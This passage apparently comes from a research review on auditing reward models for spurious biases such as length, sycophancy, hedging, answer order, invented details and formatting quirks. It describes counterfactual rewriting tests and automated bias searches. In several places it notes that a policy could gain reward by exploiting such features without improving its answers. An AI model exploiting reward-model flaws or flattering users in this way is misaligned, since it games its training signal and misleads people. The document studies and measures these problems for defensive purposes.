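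They did this for two older language models trained on the same data, BERT and RoBERTa. BERT relied on nine of the patterns and RoBERTa on six. Both models were tested on the same rewritten examples, so the three patterns that only BERT used are good evidence that a correlation in the data need not become a bias in the model. The pattern with the highest odds ratio (10.0) failed the test for both models, but only 27 examples were available, too few to detect a small effect reliably.

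A reward model can also favor a feature that doesn't correlate with the preference labels in its training data. Singhal and colleagues balanced the RLCD training data for length, but the reward model still scored longer responses higher. Auditing only the data can therefore flag features that the reward model doesn't favor and miss ones that it does.

### Learning the features from the text

Simple code that counts bullet points can't easily be adapted to recognise a condescending tone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to code features or list them in advance by learning them from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model produces to represent texts. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a few active features from a larger set. The autoencoder is applied to embeddings of the dataset's responses, not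 to a reward model's internal activations.

Verhoeven and colleagues applied a version of this method to their own data. They subtracted the embedding of the rejected response from that of the chosen one and trained a network with 32 features on the differences. About 4 of the features are active for any pair. A language model then described what the pairs that most strongly activated each feature had in common. The researchers checked each description by having a second language model use it to label other pairs, and they kept it only if the labels correlated with the feature.

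This search found length without anyone having listed it as a feature to check. In PRISM, the reward models could predict some pairs only after training on them, and the chosen responses in those pairs were brief, sometimes a single word. In COMMUNITY, the features hardly distinguished one group of pairs from another, probably because one model wrote all the responses, so they differed less. Movva and colleagues address this by separating the preferences a dataset could measure from those its annotators expressed. If two responses are equally polite, the choice between them doesn't show whether the annotator prefers politeness.

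*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that a few features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, which applies the same approach to six datasets, puts the number at five to ten. Surprisingly, users of LMArena, the later name of Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. The labels in RewardBench 2's Safety subset favour refusals, so the same feature has opposite effects in two widely used datasets. Movva and colleagues report that relabelling the harmful examples produced a 37% gain in safety without reducing general performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the labels and observed a change in the model.

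A method designed to find the few features with the most signal is less suited to finding rare ones. A phrase that appears in one response in a thousand explains little of the variation in a dataset, so an autoencoder with 32 features is unlikely to learn one for it. But optimisation can still make the phrase common if it receives a large reward.

### An audit with a planted feature

Researchers rarely know which features a search should find. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted a feature so that they would know. Their data are real-world judgements of creative work, such as upvotes on jokes and stories, rather than chat preferences. They added a footnote mark to the end of 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. The mark alone then predicted popularity with an AUC of 0.70, meaning that ranking jokes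 by the mark, with ties broken at random, would place a popular joke above an unpopular one 70% of the time (chance is 50%).

The researchers wrote two scoring criteria that detected the mark. One described it literally, and the other disguised it as craft, "typographic closure after the punchline". Their audit classified both as spurious and flagged none of 112 genuine criteria. This shows that the audit can sort criteria, but not that it can discover a hidden feature, because the researchers themselves wrote the criteria that pointed to the mark.

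Two of the three statistical tests that caught the criteria required knowing about the mark. One checked how well formatting variables, including the presence of the mark, explained the scores. Another compared jokes within the marked and unmarked groups, where the AUC fell to 0.50. The third needed no prior knowledge of the mark. It trained a classifier to predict popularity from short sequences of characters, and the criteria's scores correlated with the classifier's at about 0.6. A fourth test, which scrambled the word order, failed to detect the mark.

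The audit also relied heavily on judgement. The statistical tests flagged only 6 of 68 other criteria on the researchers' list of spurious ones. A language model had to classify the rest by deciding whether each described the work's quality or something incidental. Spangher and colleagues accept this, arguing that statistics alone can't determine what counts as quality.

The researchers' accidental discoveries are more informative about hidden features. In data from a cartoon caption contest, the finalists had curly quotation marks and the other entries had straight ones or none. A classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.996 without having to assess humour. Even after the researchers standardised the quotation marks, 24 other kinds of character, including emoji, appeared only in the losing entries. In a collection of 141,644 titles of proposed software changes, 85 contained an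 automatic notice that was strongly associated with the label. The character-sequence test missed the notice because it was so rare, and the researchers found it only by searching for it directly.

### What a list leaves out

Spangher and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a list is incomplete. For upvotes on short stories, 144 written criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, while a model trained on the full text reached 0.792. After the researchers statistically removed the effects of 70 suspected spurious variables, the full-text model still reached 0.737. Something that is on neither list therefore predicts upvotes. It could be another spurious feature or good writing that is hard to describe, and the size of the gap doesn't show which.

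Even a complete list of surface patterns might not reveal a shortcut such as which model wrote the response. Suppose people always prefer model A's responses to model B's, and 100 independent habits of phrasing each appear in 55% of A's responses and 45% of B's. Each habit has an odds ratio of 1.49, just below the minimum that Ravuru and Srivastava require, so their search would discard all of them. But a reward model that scored responses by counting these habits would score A's response higher in about 92% of pairs.

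A classifier trained on the full text could also learn to count them. Its accuracy would show that the text contains some signal, but its most predictive phrases would reflect many ordinary writing habits, none of them suspicious. Verhoeven and colleagues could attribute the pattern in PRISM to the source model because the dataset records which model wrote each response.

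## Testing a named feature by rewriting responses

A search through preference data identifies candidate spurious features. To test whether a reward model responds to one of them, a researcher can change that feature in a response, leave the rest alone, and score both versions.

It is easier to score responses that already exist and compare two averages:

observed difference = average reward with the feature − average reward without it

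*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. Suppose the most negative film reviews in a dataset also have the most typos. A reward model that penalizes typos and is unaffected by sentiment will score the negative reviews lower, so the comparison will make it look as if the model rewards positive sentiment. Collecting more reviews from the same source won't fix this.

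The quantity of interest is the average effect of changing the feature:

average effect = E[R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀)]

Here x is a prompt, y₁ and y₀ are versions of one response with and without the feature, and E is the average over the dataset. The two versions form a *counterfactual pair*, meaning they differ only in that feature. Real datasets rarely contain both versions, so someone has to write the missing one. The effect can also depend on whether the original response has the feature. Removing lists from answers that have them might lower the reward more than adding lists to plain answers raises it, because people tend to write lists where they suit the content. Reber and colleagues estimate the average effect separately for responses with and without the feature, then combine the two averages in proportion to the number of responses of each kind.

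### What a rewriter changes by accident

Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o write the missing versions, with instructions to change one feature and nothing else, but it often changed other things too. One film review full of misspelled names had a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it so that it no longer began with a vowel, but also corrected the spelling, and the reward rose to −5.6. Another response was a chatbot's reply that it didn't understand a question about "task rabbit". GPT-4o was told to make this reply more positive, and it explained what TaskRabbit is.

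Length has the same problem. A short answer about the history of shooting games, which opens without capital letters, scored 0.117 on the reward model ArmoRM. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and when GPT-4o shortened that version, the score fell only to 0.147. Unless the shortened text was still much longer than the original, most of the gain came from something other than length, such as the tidier writing.

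### Cancelling the error with a second rewrite

RATE compares the rewrite with a rewrite of the rewrite, so that both texts have been through GPT-4o. To see why this works, split the reward into two parts. Part A depends on the feature and on things the rewriter never changes, such as the topic. Part B depends on things it may change by accident, such as spelling. For a long original and a shortened rewrite,

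original − rewrite = A(long) − A(short) + B(original) − B(rewrite)

The first two terms are the effect of length and the last two are the error. Nobody can measure the error directly, because that would take the perfect short version that the rewriter failed to produce. Now let the rewriter make the short version long again:

second rewrite − first rewrite = A(long) − A(short) + B(second rewrite) − B(first rewrite)

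If both rewrites leave the text equally tidy on average, the last two terms cancel.

In an invented example, length is worth 0.3 points and GPT-4o's tidying is worth 0.5.

| Version | Reward |
|---|---|
| Long original | 1.0 |
| Rewritten to be short | 1.0 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| Rewritten to be long again | 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5 |

One rewrite gives 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so length seems to lower the reward. Two rewrites give 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, which is correct. The second rewrite doesn't add another 0.5 because the text is already tidy.

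With a short original, the error is in the other direction, and a single rewrite gives 0.8. If the dataset has equal numbers of long and short originals, the two errors cancel and a single rewrite gives 0.3 on average. With three long originals for every short one, the average is 0.05. The second rewrite therefore matters most when the two groups differ in size or in how much tidying they need, and researchers rarely know beforehand whether they do.

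Reber and colleagues prove that their estimate is right on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and parts A and B must simply add together. They stress that the proof only shows the method can work, since real rewriters aren't guaranteed to meet these conditions. The first assumption fails if, say, GPT-4o adds a helpful illustration worth 0.2 points whenever it lengthens an answer and removes it whenever it shortens one. The estimate then becomes 0.5, and further rewrites don't help because every lengthening brings the illustration back. The second assumption fails if, say, length affects the reward only in well-edited text. RATE would then measure an effect that the untidy originals don't show.

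### Trying the method where the answer is known

To check the method, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel and left the others unchanged. The true effect of the first letter on a reward model's score should be about zero. As they added more typos, the observed difference and the single-rewrite estimate both showed a growing penalty for vowels, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

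In a second test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model. They resampled film reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The observed difference in scores between long and short reviews suggested that the classifier favoured length, while both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero. The single-rewrite estimate did drift, though, as the correlation between length and sentiment grew.

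They then used RATE to compare two real reward models. NCSOFT, a Korean company, had trained its model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the new model improves on FsfairX less than the observed difference suggests, and may have started to penalise complexity.

Reber and colleagues go further and suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of careless comparisons. Eight randomly chosen answers in their appendix, which GPT-4o lengthened or shortened, are consistent with this. The average length effect on ArmoRM is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two. Eight answers are far too few for an estimate, though. Length also isn't a yes-or-no property, so GPT-4o may change an answer's length by less than the usual gap between long and short answers in the dataset. RATE will then give a smaller effect than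 the observed difference, even for a reward model that only counts words. The claim fits poorly with results from older reward models. Singhal and colleagues found that almost none of the reward gained on WebGPT remained once they compared answers of similar length.

### Comparing the reward model with people

A reward model that responds to a feature isn't necessarily wrong, because people may like the feature too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore asked people to judge the same pairs as the models. The study used 100 questions for each of five features: length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user and echoing their language) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones). The sycophancy questions all contained an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. The vagueness questions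 were about language-processing research, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

GPT-4o answered each question, rewrote the answer to strengthen the feature, and then rewrote that version to weaken the feature. As in RATE, the two rewrites form the pair. The researchers scored the pairs with three LLM judges and four reward models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority decided.

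On average, the reward models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The first figure is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because structure raises the average. The models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people did so about equally often. Length is a clearer case, since the models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%. The models preferred the version with more jargon slightly less than half the time (47.5%), but people did so only 20.9% of the time, so this bias shows only in the comparison with people.

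For sycophancy, the reward models chose the agreeable version slightly less often than people did. This fits the earlier finding by Verhoeven and colleagues that reward models did worse on pairs where people had chosen the more sycophantic response. The LLM judges preferred the agreeable version in 75 to 85% of pairs, compared with about half for people. In this test, someone who used an LLM judge to check a reward model for sycophancy would have relied on the more biased of the two.

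The 39.4% includes ordinary disagreement as well as bias. If a model and a group of people each prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs, but choose independently, they will disagree on about half of the pairs even though neither likes flattery more than the other. The human labels are also noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues score agreement among the three annotators as 1 for a unanimous vote and two thirds for a split vote. Three people choosing at random would average 75%, or slightly less because the annotators could also call a tie. The length pairs scored 71.9% and the sycophancy pairs 74.1%, so the majority vote on any single one of these pairs means little. The overall rates are more reliable, since 33.7% of about 90 pairs is well below half. Vagueness had the highest agreement, 85.7%, but its annotators were the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

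Another of their measures avoids some of this by correlating the amount of each feature with the choices. Averaged over the five features, the correlation is −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so people tend slightly to choose responses with less of these features, while the model tends to prefer responses with more. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, not their opposite signs.

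The training data offer a partial explanation. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A reward model could pick up this small imbalance, but the responses with jargon also differed in other ways that may explain the annotators' choices.

The paper's own examples show how hard clean pairs are to make. One sentence on the benefits of exercise, in its lengthened version, also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, names jogging and cycling, and mentions cortisol. It contains more information and more jargon than the short version. The example of a vague answer has eight labelled headings, while its specific counterpart is written as prose. A reward model that likes structure might choose the vague answer for its headings. A second rewrite can't cancel this,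 because the headings arrive with the vagueness and leave with it. (The appendix also prints the instruction for removing flattery where the one for removing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that instruction, the structure results would be hard to interpret.)

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on pairs in which the version with more of the feature always loses. Disagreement with people fell by 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The researchers attribute the increases to correcting models that had been no more biased than people. Both increases are small enough to be chance, but developers may overcorrect in this way whenever they penalise a feature without checking how much people like it.

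### Newer reward models that penalise length

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of overcorrection for length. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because a correct solution stays correct at any length, so they didn't need human judgement. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters attempted each problem 100 times. For each problem, the researchers kept one incorrect solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words), then told the same model to make the correct one at least two to three times longer (477 words). A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is the original or the longer version.

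| Reward model | Prefers the short correct solution | Prefers the long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, can't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they are about equally long. When the lengths differ, it usually picks the longer solution. The four newer models do the opposite. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which the developers had curated to remove the preference for length.

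However, this test uses a single rewrite, so only the long solution has been through the rewriter. The rewriter is a fairly small model and may have introduced errors or repetition in the extra 300 words, which a good reward model should penalize. Shortening the long solution again, as RATE does, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

Evidence of a penalty is also weaker at ordinary lengths. Fein and colleagues had a smaller Llama model write 64 solutions to each of several hundred problems, then correlated reward with length among solutions to the same problem. The average correlation was +0.30 for DeBERTa but between −0.02 and +0.03 for the other four models. Length seems to affect the rewards from those four only when a solution is far longer than usual.

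On RewardBench 2, by contrast, reward and length correlate positively for all five models, at 0.61 for DeBERTa and 0.27 to 0.47 for the others. An auditor with only these figures might conclude that AllenAI's model (0.37) favours length, and add a length penalty to a model that already penalises long solutions. The model may treat length differently on RewardBench 2, which covers far more than mathematics. But the correlation also pools different prompts, and prompts that call for long answers may receive better ones, which could produce a positive correlation even if the model doesn't favour length.

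The distinction between pooled and within-prompt correlations matters for best-of-N, which only compares responses to the same prompt. On a set of general instructions, the correction by Huang and colleagues cut the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the within-prompt average rose from 0.10 to 0.12. A developer who checked only the pooled figure would have thought the bias was almost gone.

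Other reward models still favour length. *Process reward models* score each step of a solution instead of the whole. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened individual steps by repeating them or by having a language model pad them out, and the longer steps consistently scored higher. Repetition is useful evidence because it adds no information and requires no rewriter. The direction of length bias varies so much between models that we can infer little about one model from a result for another.

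### Edits that don't need a rewriter

Some features can be changed without altering the substance of a response. To test how reward models treat uncertainty, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. When the correct answer began with this phrase, the five reward models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, all five models preferred a plainly stated wrong answer to the hedged correct answer more than half the time.

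A small penalty for hesitation could be reasonable, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hesitant one. But hesitation should raise the score of a wrong answer, and in these models it rarely did. On the same mathematics questions, the four newer models preferred the hesitant version of a wrong answer in at most 6% of cases. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, where it preferred the hesitant version 63% of the time.

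The order of the options in a question is even easier to change. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option between first and last place and scored the same response each time, so only the order can explain a difference in accuracy. The average gap reached 37 points for DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, and 24 points for the newer models, which tended to favour the first. On some question sets there was almost no gap.

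For sycophancy, they added a line to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer, and counted only questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models sided with the user from 24% (Skywork-Qwen 8B) to 63% (DeBERTa) of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models favored agreeable responses no more than people did, but they tested different models and a different feature. Their test varies the tone of a response, while this one measures whether the reward model accepts a false statement. A reward model could pass the tone test and fail the other, so a developer who had run only the tone test might report that it isn't sycophantic.

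Exact edits test very little, because a reward model could penalise "I'm not entirely sure" and ignore "roughly" or "the evidence is mixed". Fein and colleagues have some evidence that the effect is broader, but it comes from looking inside the models.

### Removing one direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues took the reward model's final internal state, a long list of numbers h, averaged it over long correct solutions, subtracted its average over short correct ones, and scaled the result to length one. The result, p, is the direction in which the model's state moves when a solution gets longer. They then removed this direction from every state:

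h_new = h − (p·h)p

The final layer of a reward model is typically a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, so removing p subtracts (w·p)(p·h) from the reward. Suppose p·h is 5 for long solutions and 1 for short ones, and w·p is −0.4. The model then scores long solutions 1.6 points lower than short ones because of their length, and removing p eliminates that difference.

After the removal, AllenAI's model preferred the long correct solution 75.5% of the time, up from 56.2%, and its accuracy hardly changed when the correct solution was short. DeBERTa's accuracy when the correct solution was long fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about as good as guessing, because its earlier accuracy had come from a preference for length.

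Because p comes from rewritten solutions, it also contains whatever else the rewriter changed. But removing it had a sensible effect on the ordinary responses in RewardBench 2. DeBERTa's correlation between reward and length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07, while that of AllenAI's model rose from 0.37 to 0.44, as one would expect if the removal lifted a penalty on length. The hesitation direction came from a single phrase, but it also captured something about hedging in general. In 257 RewardBench 2 comparisons where removing it changed which response won, GPT-5.1 rated the new winners as more uncertain than the old ones (3.3 out of 10, compared with 2.4).

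Fein and colleagues sort biases by how well this treatment works on them. They call length, hesitation and answer order *low-complexity*, because removing one or two directions (several for answer order) usually reduces the bias with few side effects. Sycophancy and a preference for particular models' styles are *high-complexity*, because a simple removal doesn't work. When they removed the direction for agreeing with the user, AllenAI's model favored agreeing with wrong users more often on the mathematics questions (89% instead of 76%). It also favored correct suggestions far less often on questions it would otherwise have got wrong (28% instead of 96%).

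They measured style by comparing a response's probability under one language model with its median probability under nine others. Across 4,800 responses, the correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.37 for one pairing of language model and reward model. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. Because this comparison is observational, part of the effect may come from real differences in quality, as with the source models in PRISM. But quality can't explain all of it, because on the same responses, text typical of Llama 2 7B scored higher with DeBERTa (a correlation of 0.16) and lower with Skywork-Llama (−0.21). At least one of these two reward models must be responding to something other than quality. It is more likely to be DeBERTa, which gets only 26% of RewardBench 2 right, while the others get 70% or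 more.

As further support for the two categories, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise each feature from the reward model's internal state, before and after removing one direction. The table gives the range of AUC across the five reward models. An AUC of 0.5 is chance.

| Feature | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hesitation | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
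| Answer order | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Sycophancy | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

These figures don't separate the categories well. Style nearly disappears after one removal, much as length does, and answer order is as hard to recognise as style in two of the models. The sycophancy row isn't comparable with the others, because its classifier had to distinguish agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a wrong one. A low score there means that both kinds of agreement look alike inside the model. The model might still represent agreement as a single direction, but removing it would also remove agreement with correct users. The two categories are therefore more useful for choosing a remedy than for judging how hard a bias is to find. Fein and colleagues detected sycophancy with the same sort of simple edit they used for hesitation.

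### What can be rewritten, and who names it

The method works best for features that a rewriter can change without altering the meaning, such as the order of options, a stock phrase, bold text or the curly quotation marks in the caption contest. Length, structure and jargon are harder because changing them usually changes the information in the text too, and the researcher has to read the pairs to see how much. Reber and colleagues accept that judging the quality of a rewrite is ultimately subjective.

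Some features can't be separated from the content. When asked to make a statement about a criminal justice degree more negative, GPT-4o changed "is able to" to "unable to", which made the statement false. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o reversed the change. The second rewrite can't correct for this, because it removes the false claim along with the negative tone. A reward model that scored only accuracy could produce the same numbers. Other features are undefined for some texts. A neutral question about folding clothes has no mood to reverse, and after two rewrites it was about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size".

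As with length, opposite effects can cancel in an average, for example if lists raise the reward for recipes and lower it for condolences. The result also applies only to the audit distribution, and Reber and colleagues note that it doesn't show how a language model trained on the reward will behave.

Rewriting responses is cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice, or $2.40 per thousand reviews, so a developer could test hundreds of features for less than the price of a small annotation project. But the instruction to GPT-4o has to name the feature. Language models can propose features to test, and some benchmarks contain ready-made variants in different styles, but in both cases a person or a model must have thought of the feature first.

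In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to methods for removing bias, most of which require developers to specify the spurious features beforehand. Their training method doesn't need such a list because it tries to separate the information that should affect the reward from everything else. To check whether this worked, they tested the resulting reward models for length bias and sycophancy.

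## Automated search for biases nobody has named

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose features to test. The model then received the results of rewriting tests and wrote variations on the features that did best.

They count a feature A as a bias if it meets two conditions:

- R(A) > 0, where R(A) is the average change in reward when a rewriter adds A to a response
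- J(A) < 0.5, where J(A) is the share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the version with A

The second condition excludes features that should be rewarded, such as code that runs. Because this condition relies on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the search also discards any spurious feature that the judge favors.

### Proposing, testing and selecting

The researchers wrote 20 topics, from Python debugging to the interpretation of dreams, and generated a set of user prompts for each. Six open language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers.

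The program then gave a language model several answers to the same prompt with the scores reversed, so that the answers the reward model scored highest appeared to have the lowest scores. The language model listed features that were more common in the apparently bad answers. The reversal encourages it to look for faults. Its instructions didn't mention reward model biases, because mentioning them might have led it to list the well-known ones. After merging similar proposals, the program kept 64 features per topic.

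To test a feature, GPT-5-mini added it to existing answers to 16 or 32 prompts. The original answer served as the version without the feature, which saves money but means that the model rewrote only one text in each pair. The program dropped the weakest features and kept about 16 that best combined a high effect on reward with low approval from the judge. The language model wrote four variations on each remaining feature, and the cycle began again. After five rounds and 320 features per topic, ten remained.

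The researchers tested these ten features on new prompts with three rewriters, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of features tested, and required a corrected p-value below 0.05 for both the reward model and the judge. At most about five features per topic passed. The researchers then removed duplicates and any feature that people wouldn't find undesirable, so human judgment still partly determined what counted as a bias.

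The remaining features went through a final test on prompts that the search had never used. This time the threshold was 0.01, and the result had to hold for at least two of the three rewriters.

### What the search found

The target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics, and 10 of the candidates passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. Those 10 came from five topics: made-up events, the model's own consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories and unethical requests. The table shows five of the 17 candidates, with results in the order GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast.

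| Feature (topic) | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words (politics) | +1.27, +1.20, +1.00 | 2%, 2%, 2% | Yes |
| Quotation from a named official, no source (made-up events) | +1.29, +1.24, +1.10 | 18%, 14%, 8% | Yes |
| Encouragement to gather evidence (conspiracy theories) | +1.73, +2.08, −0.17 | 32%, 55%, 11% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end (Python) | +0.96, +0.93, +0.88 | 50%, 50%, 50% | No |
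| Long paragraphs instead of short lines (TikTok ideas) | +6.37, +0.27, +0.99 | 33%, 18%, 27% | No |

Adding "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by almost a point with every rewriter, but the judge showed no preference for or against it. The phrase is a clear example of a spurious feature, yet it fails the second condition, which requires the judge to disfavor the feature. That condition selects for features that do visible harm. Harmless ones can still matter, because a policy that learns to add such a phrase to every answer gains reward without improving its answers.

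### From a typing error to triple spaces

The idea of triple spaces came from one sampled answer that contained a typo. The table shows the idea at each round, with effects measured on the small batches used during the search.

| Round | Feature | Effect on reward | Judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
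| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The reward model penalized both of the first two features, so a search that kept only rewarded features would have dropped the idea immediately. The search probably kept it because the judge penalized these features even more, and the selection rule can keep a feature that is extreme on either measure.

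On the final test prompts, the effect was at least one point with all three rewriters, which was larger than the estimate made during the search. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on all 20 topics, the reward rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the model's consciousness, but fell by 2.20 for Python questions and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over the 20 topics was 0.07, so an audit that pooled the topics would have found almost no effect.

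Lists, a more familiar feature, behaved similarly. Adding them had no measurable effect on the reward across a broad mixture of 512 prompts (+0.02), but raised it by 2.30 on prompts asking for how-to guides. Searching one topic at a time therefore helps, although someone has to choose the topics.

Nobody has explained why the spaces help in some topics and hurt in others. A short program could insert the spaces without changing any words, which would rule out side effects of the rewriting.

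### When the description is too narrow

The unsourced quotation turned out to be one kind of invented detail. In one example, the original answer said it couldn't provide information about a newspaper's publication history, and the rewrite added that the editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe", had said "That's false." After seeing this, the researchers wrote a broader feature by hand, defined as specific invented details about the fictitious event that weren't obviously wrong. They told the rewriters to leave refusals as refusals.

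The broader feature raised the reward by 2.52 points, about twice as much as the quotation did, but the judge preferred the version with invented details in only 15.6% of pairs. The program had found a real bias but described only a special case of it, and the general pattern was noticed only when a person read the pairs. Penalising quotations would have left most of the problem in place.

### Breadth and false positives

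A wider search finds more biases but also produces more false alarms. Over 20 topics, this search could test up to 6,400 features. If none of them had any effect, about 320 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Retesting those features on new prompts removes most of the false alarms, and the Bonferroni correction guards against the rest, but its stricter threshold misses weak biases.

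Correcting for multiple tests reduces sensitivity modestly. With GPT-5-mini as the rewriter, the estimate for triple spaces has a margin of error of ±0.30. At that precision, one uncorrected test would detect an average effect of about 0.25 points, while the final test required about 0.5. Testing ten times as many finalists would raise that threshold only to about 0.6.

Side effects of rewriting are harder to deal with, because they are real differences between the two texts and don't shrink with more data. Each additional feature is another chance for the rewriter to change something else that raises the reward, and the selection step keeps the features for which this happens. The search used only GPT-5-mini until validation, and its results seem to show this effect: 12 of the 17 finalists have their largest reward effect with that rewriter, compared with about 6 if the three rewriters were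 interchangeable. The long paragraphs for TikTok ideas are an extreme case, worth 6.37 points with GPT-5-mini and less than one point with the others.

Requiring two of three rewriters to agree caught that one, but the rule applies to the reward and the judge separately, so a feature can pass even if only one rewriter produces both effects. For the encouragement to gather evidence, the reward rose with two rewriters and the judge disapproved with two, but both happened only with GPT-5-mini. The same is true of a feature describing the mistakes that get wrongdoers caught. Eight of the ten successes meet the full definition with at least two rewriters.

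Checking that several rewriters agree doesn't rule out a side effect they all share. Many of the original answers in the published examples are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding advice to see a mental health professional roughly quadruples the length of that answer, despite the instruction to keep the length about the same. Any rise in reward could be due to the advice, the extra length, or the answer no longer being a bare refusal. Adding a neutral sentence as long as the advice to the same refusals would help distinguish these explanations.

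Wang and colleagues checked the quality of the rewrites. GPT-5-mini gave most of them 9 or 10 out of 10 for avoiding unnecessary changes, and a language model that saw the pairs could usually name the intended feature. But a rewrite can pass both checks and still be longer, and GPT-5-mini had produced some of the rewrites it graded.

### What the search can miss

To find out which biases the first step overlooks, the researchers planted three features in an ordinary reward model: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and lists. Simple code detected each feature and added a fixed bonus to the response's reward. A second copy of the model, standing in for the judge, subtracted the same amount. The researchers added random noise to both scores to imitate the influence of everything else in a response, then checked whether the language model's proposals included the planted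 feature.

With the opening phrase, the language model often proposed the right feature even when the bonus was tiny compared with the noise, so the scores can't have contributed much to the proposal. The model seems to list whatever stands out in the text, and later steps test the list. The researchers recognise that it doesn't strictly look for what separates high scores from low ones. This approach works for greetings and headings, which any reader would mention, but the experiment doesn't show that scores can lead the search to an inconspicuous feature.

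Frequency mattered more. The language model was most likely to propose a feature when a fair share of the responses had it and a fair share didn't. But each point on the researchers' graphs comes from only 10 attempts. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, and five out of ten with anything from 24% to 76%. The experiment also covers only the first round of proposals, so nobody has measured how many planted biases the whole search would find.

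Later rounds can find features that are missing from the sampled responses. Five of the 17 finalists, including triple spaces and "Hope this helps!", appeared in 0.0% of those responses when GPT-5-mini classified them. To test whether the extra rounds helped, Wang and colleagues divided 320 features among five rounds, three rounds, or one. Five rounds did best, but the evidence is weak because they ran each version only once and only six topics produced any results.

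The search also found nothing in 13 of the 20 topics, which could mean that the reward model has no such biases there or that 320 proposals weren't enough. Wang and colleagues think they have probably caught the obvious and widespread biases, but not all of them. The evidence supports this for features that are common enough to appear in samples, familiar enough for a language model to mention, and disfavored by the judge.

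### Scoring every one-word answer

Another way to avoid relying on anyone's imagination is to score every possible response. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code.

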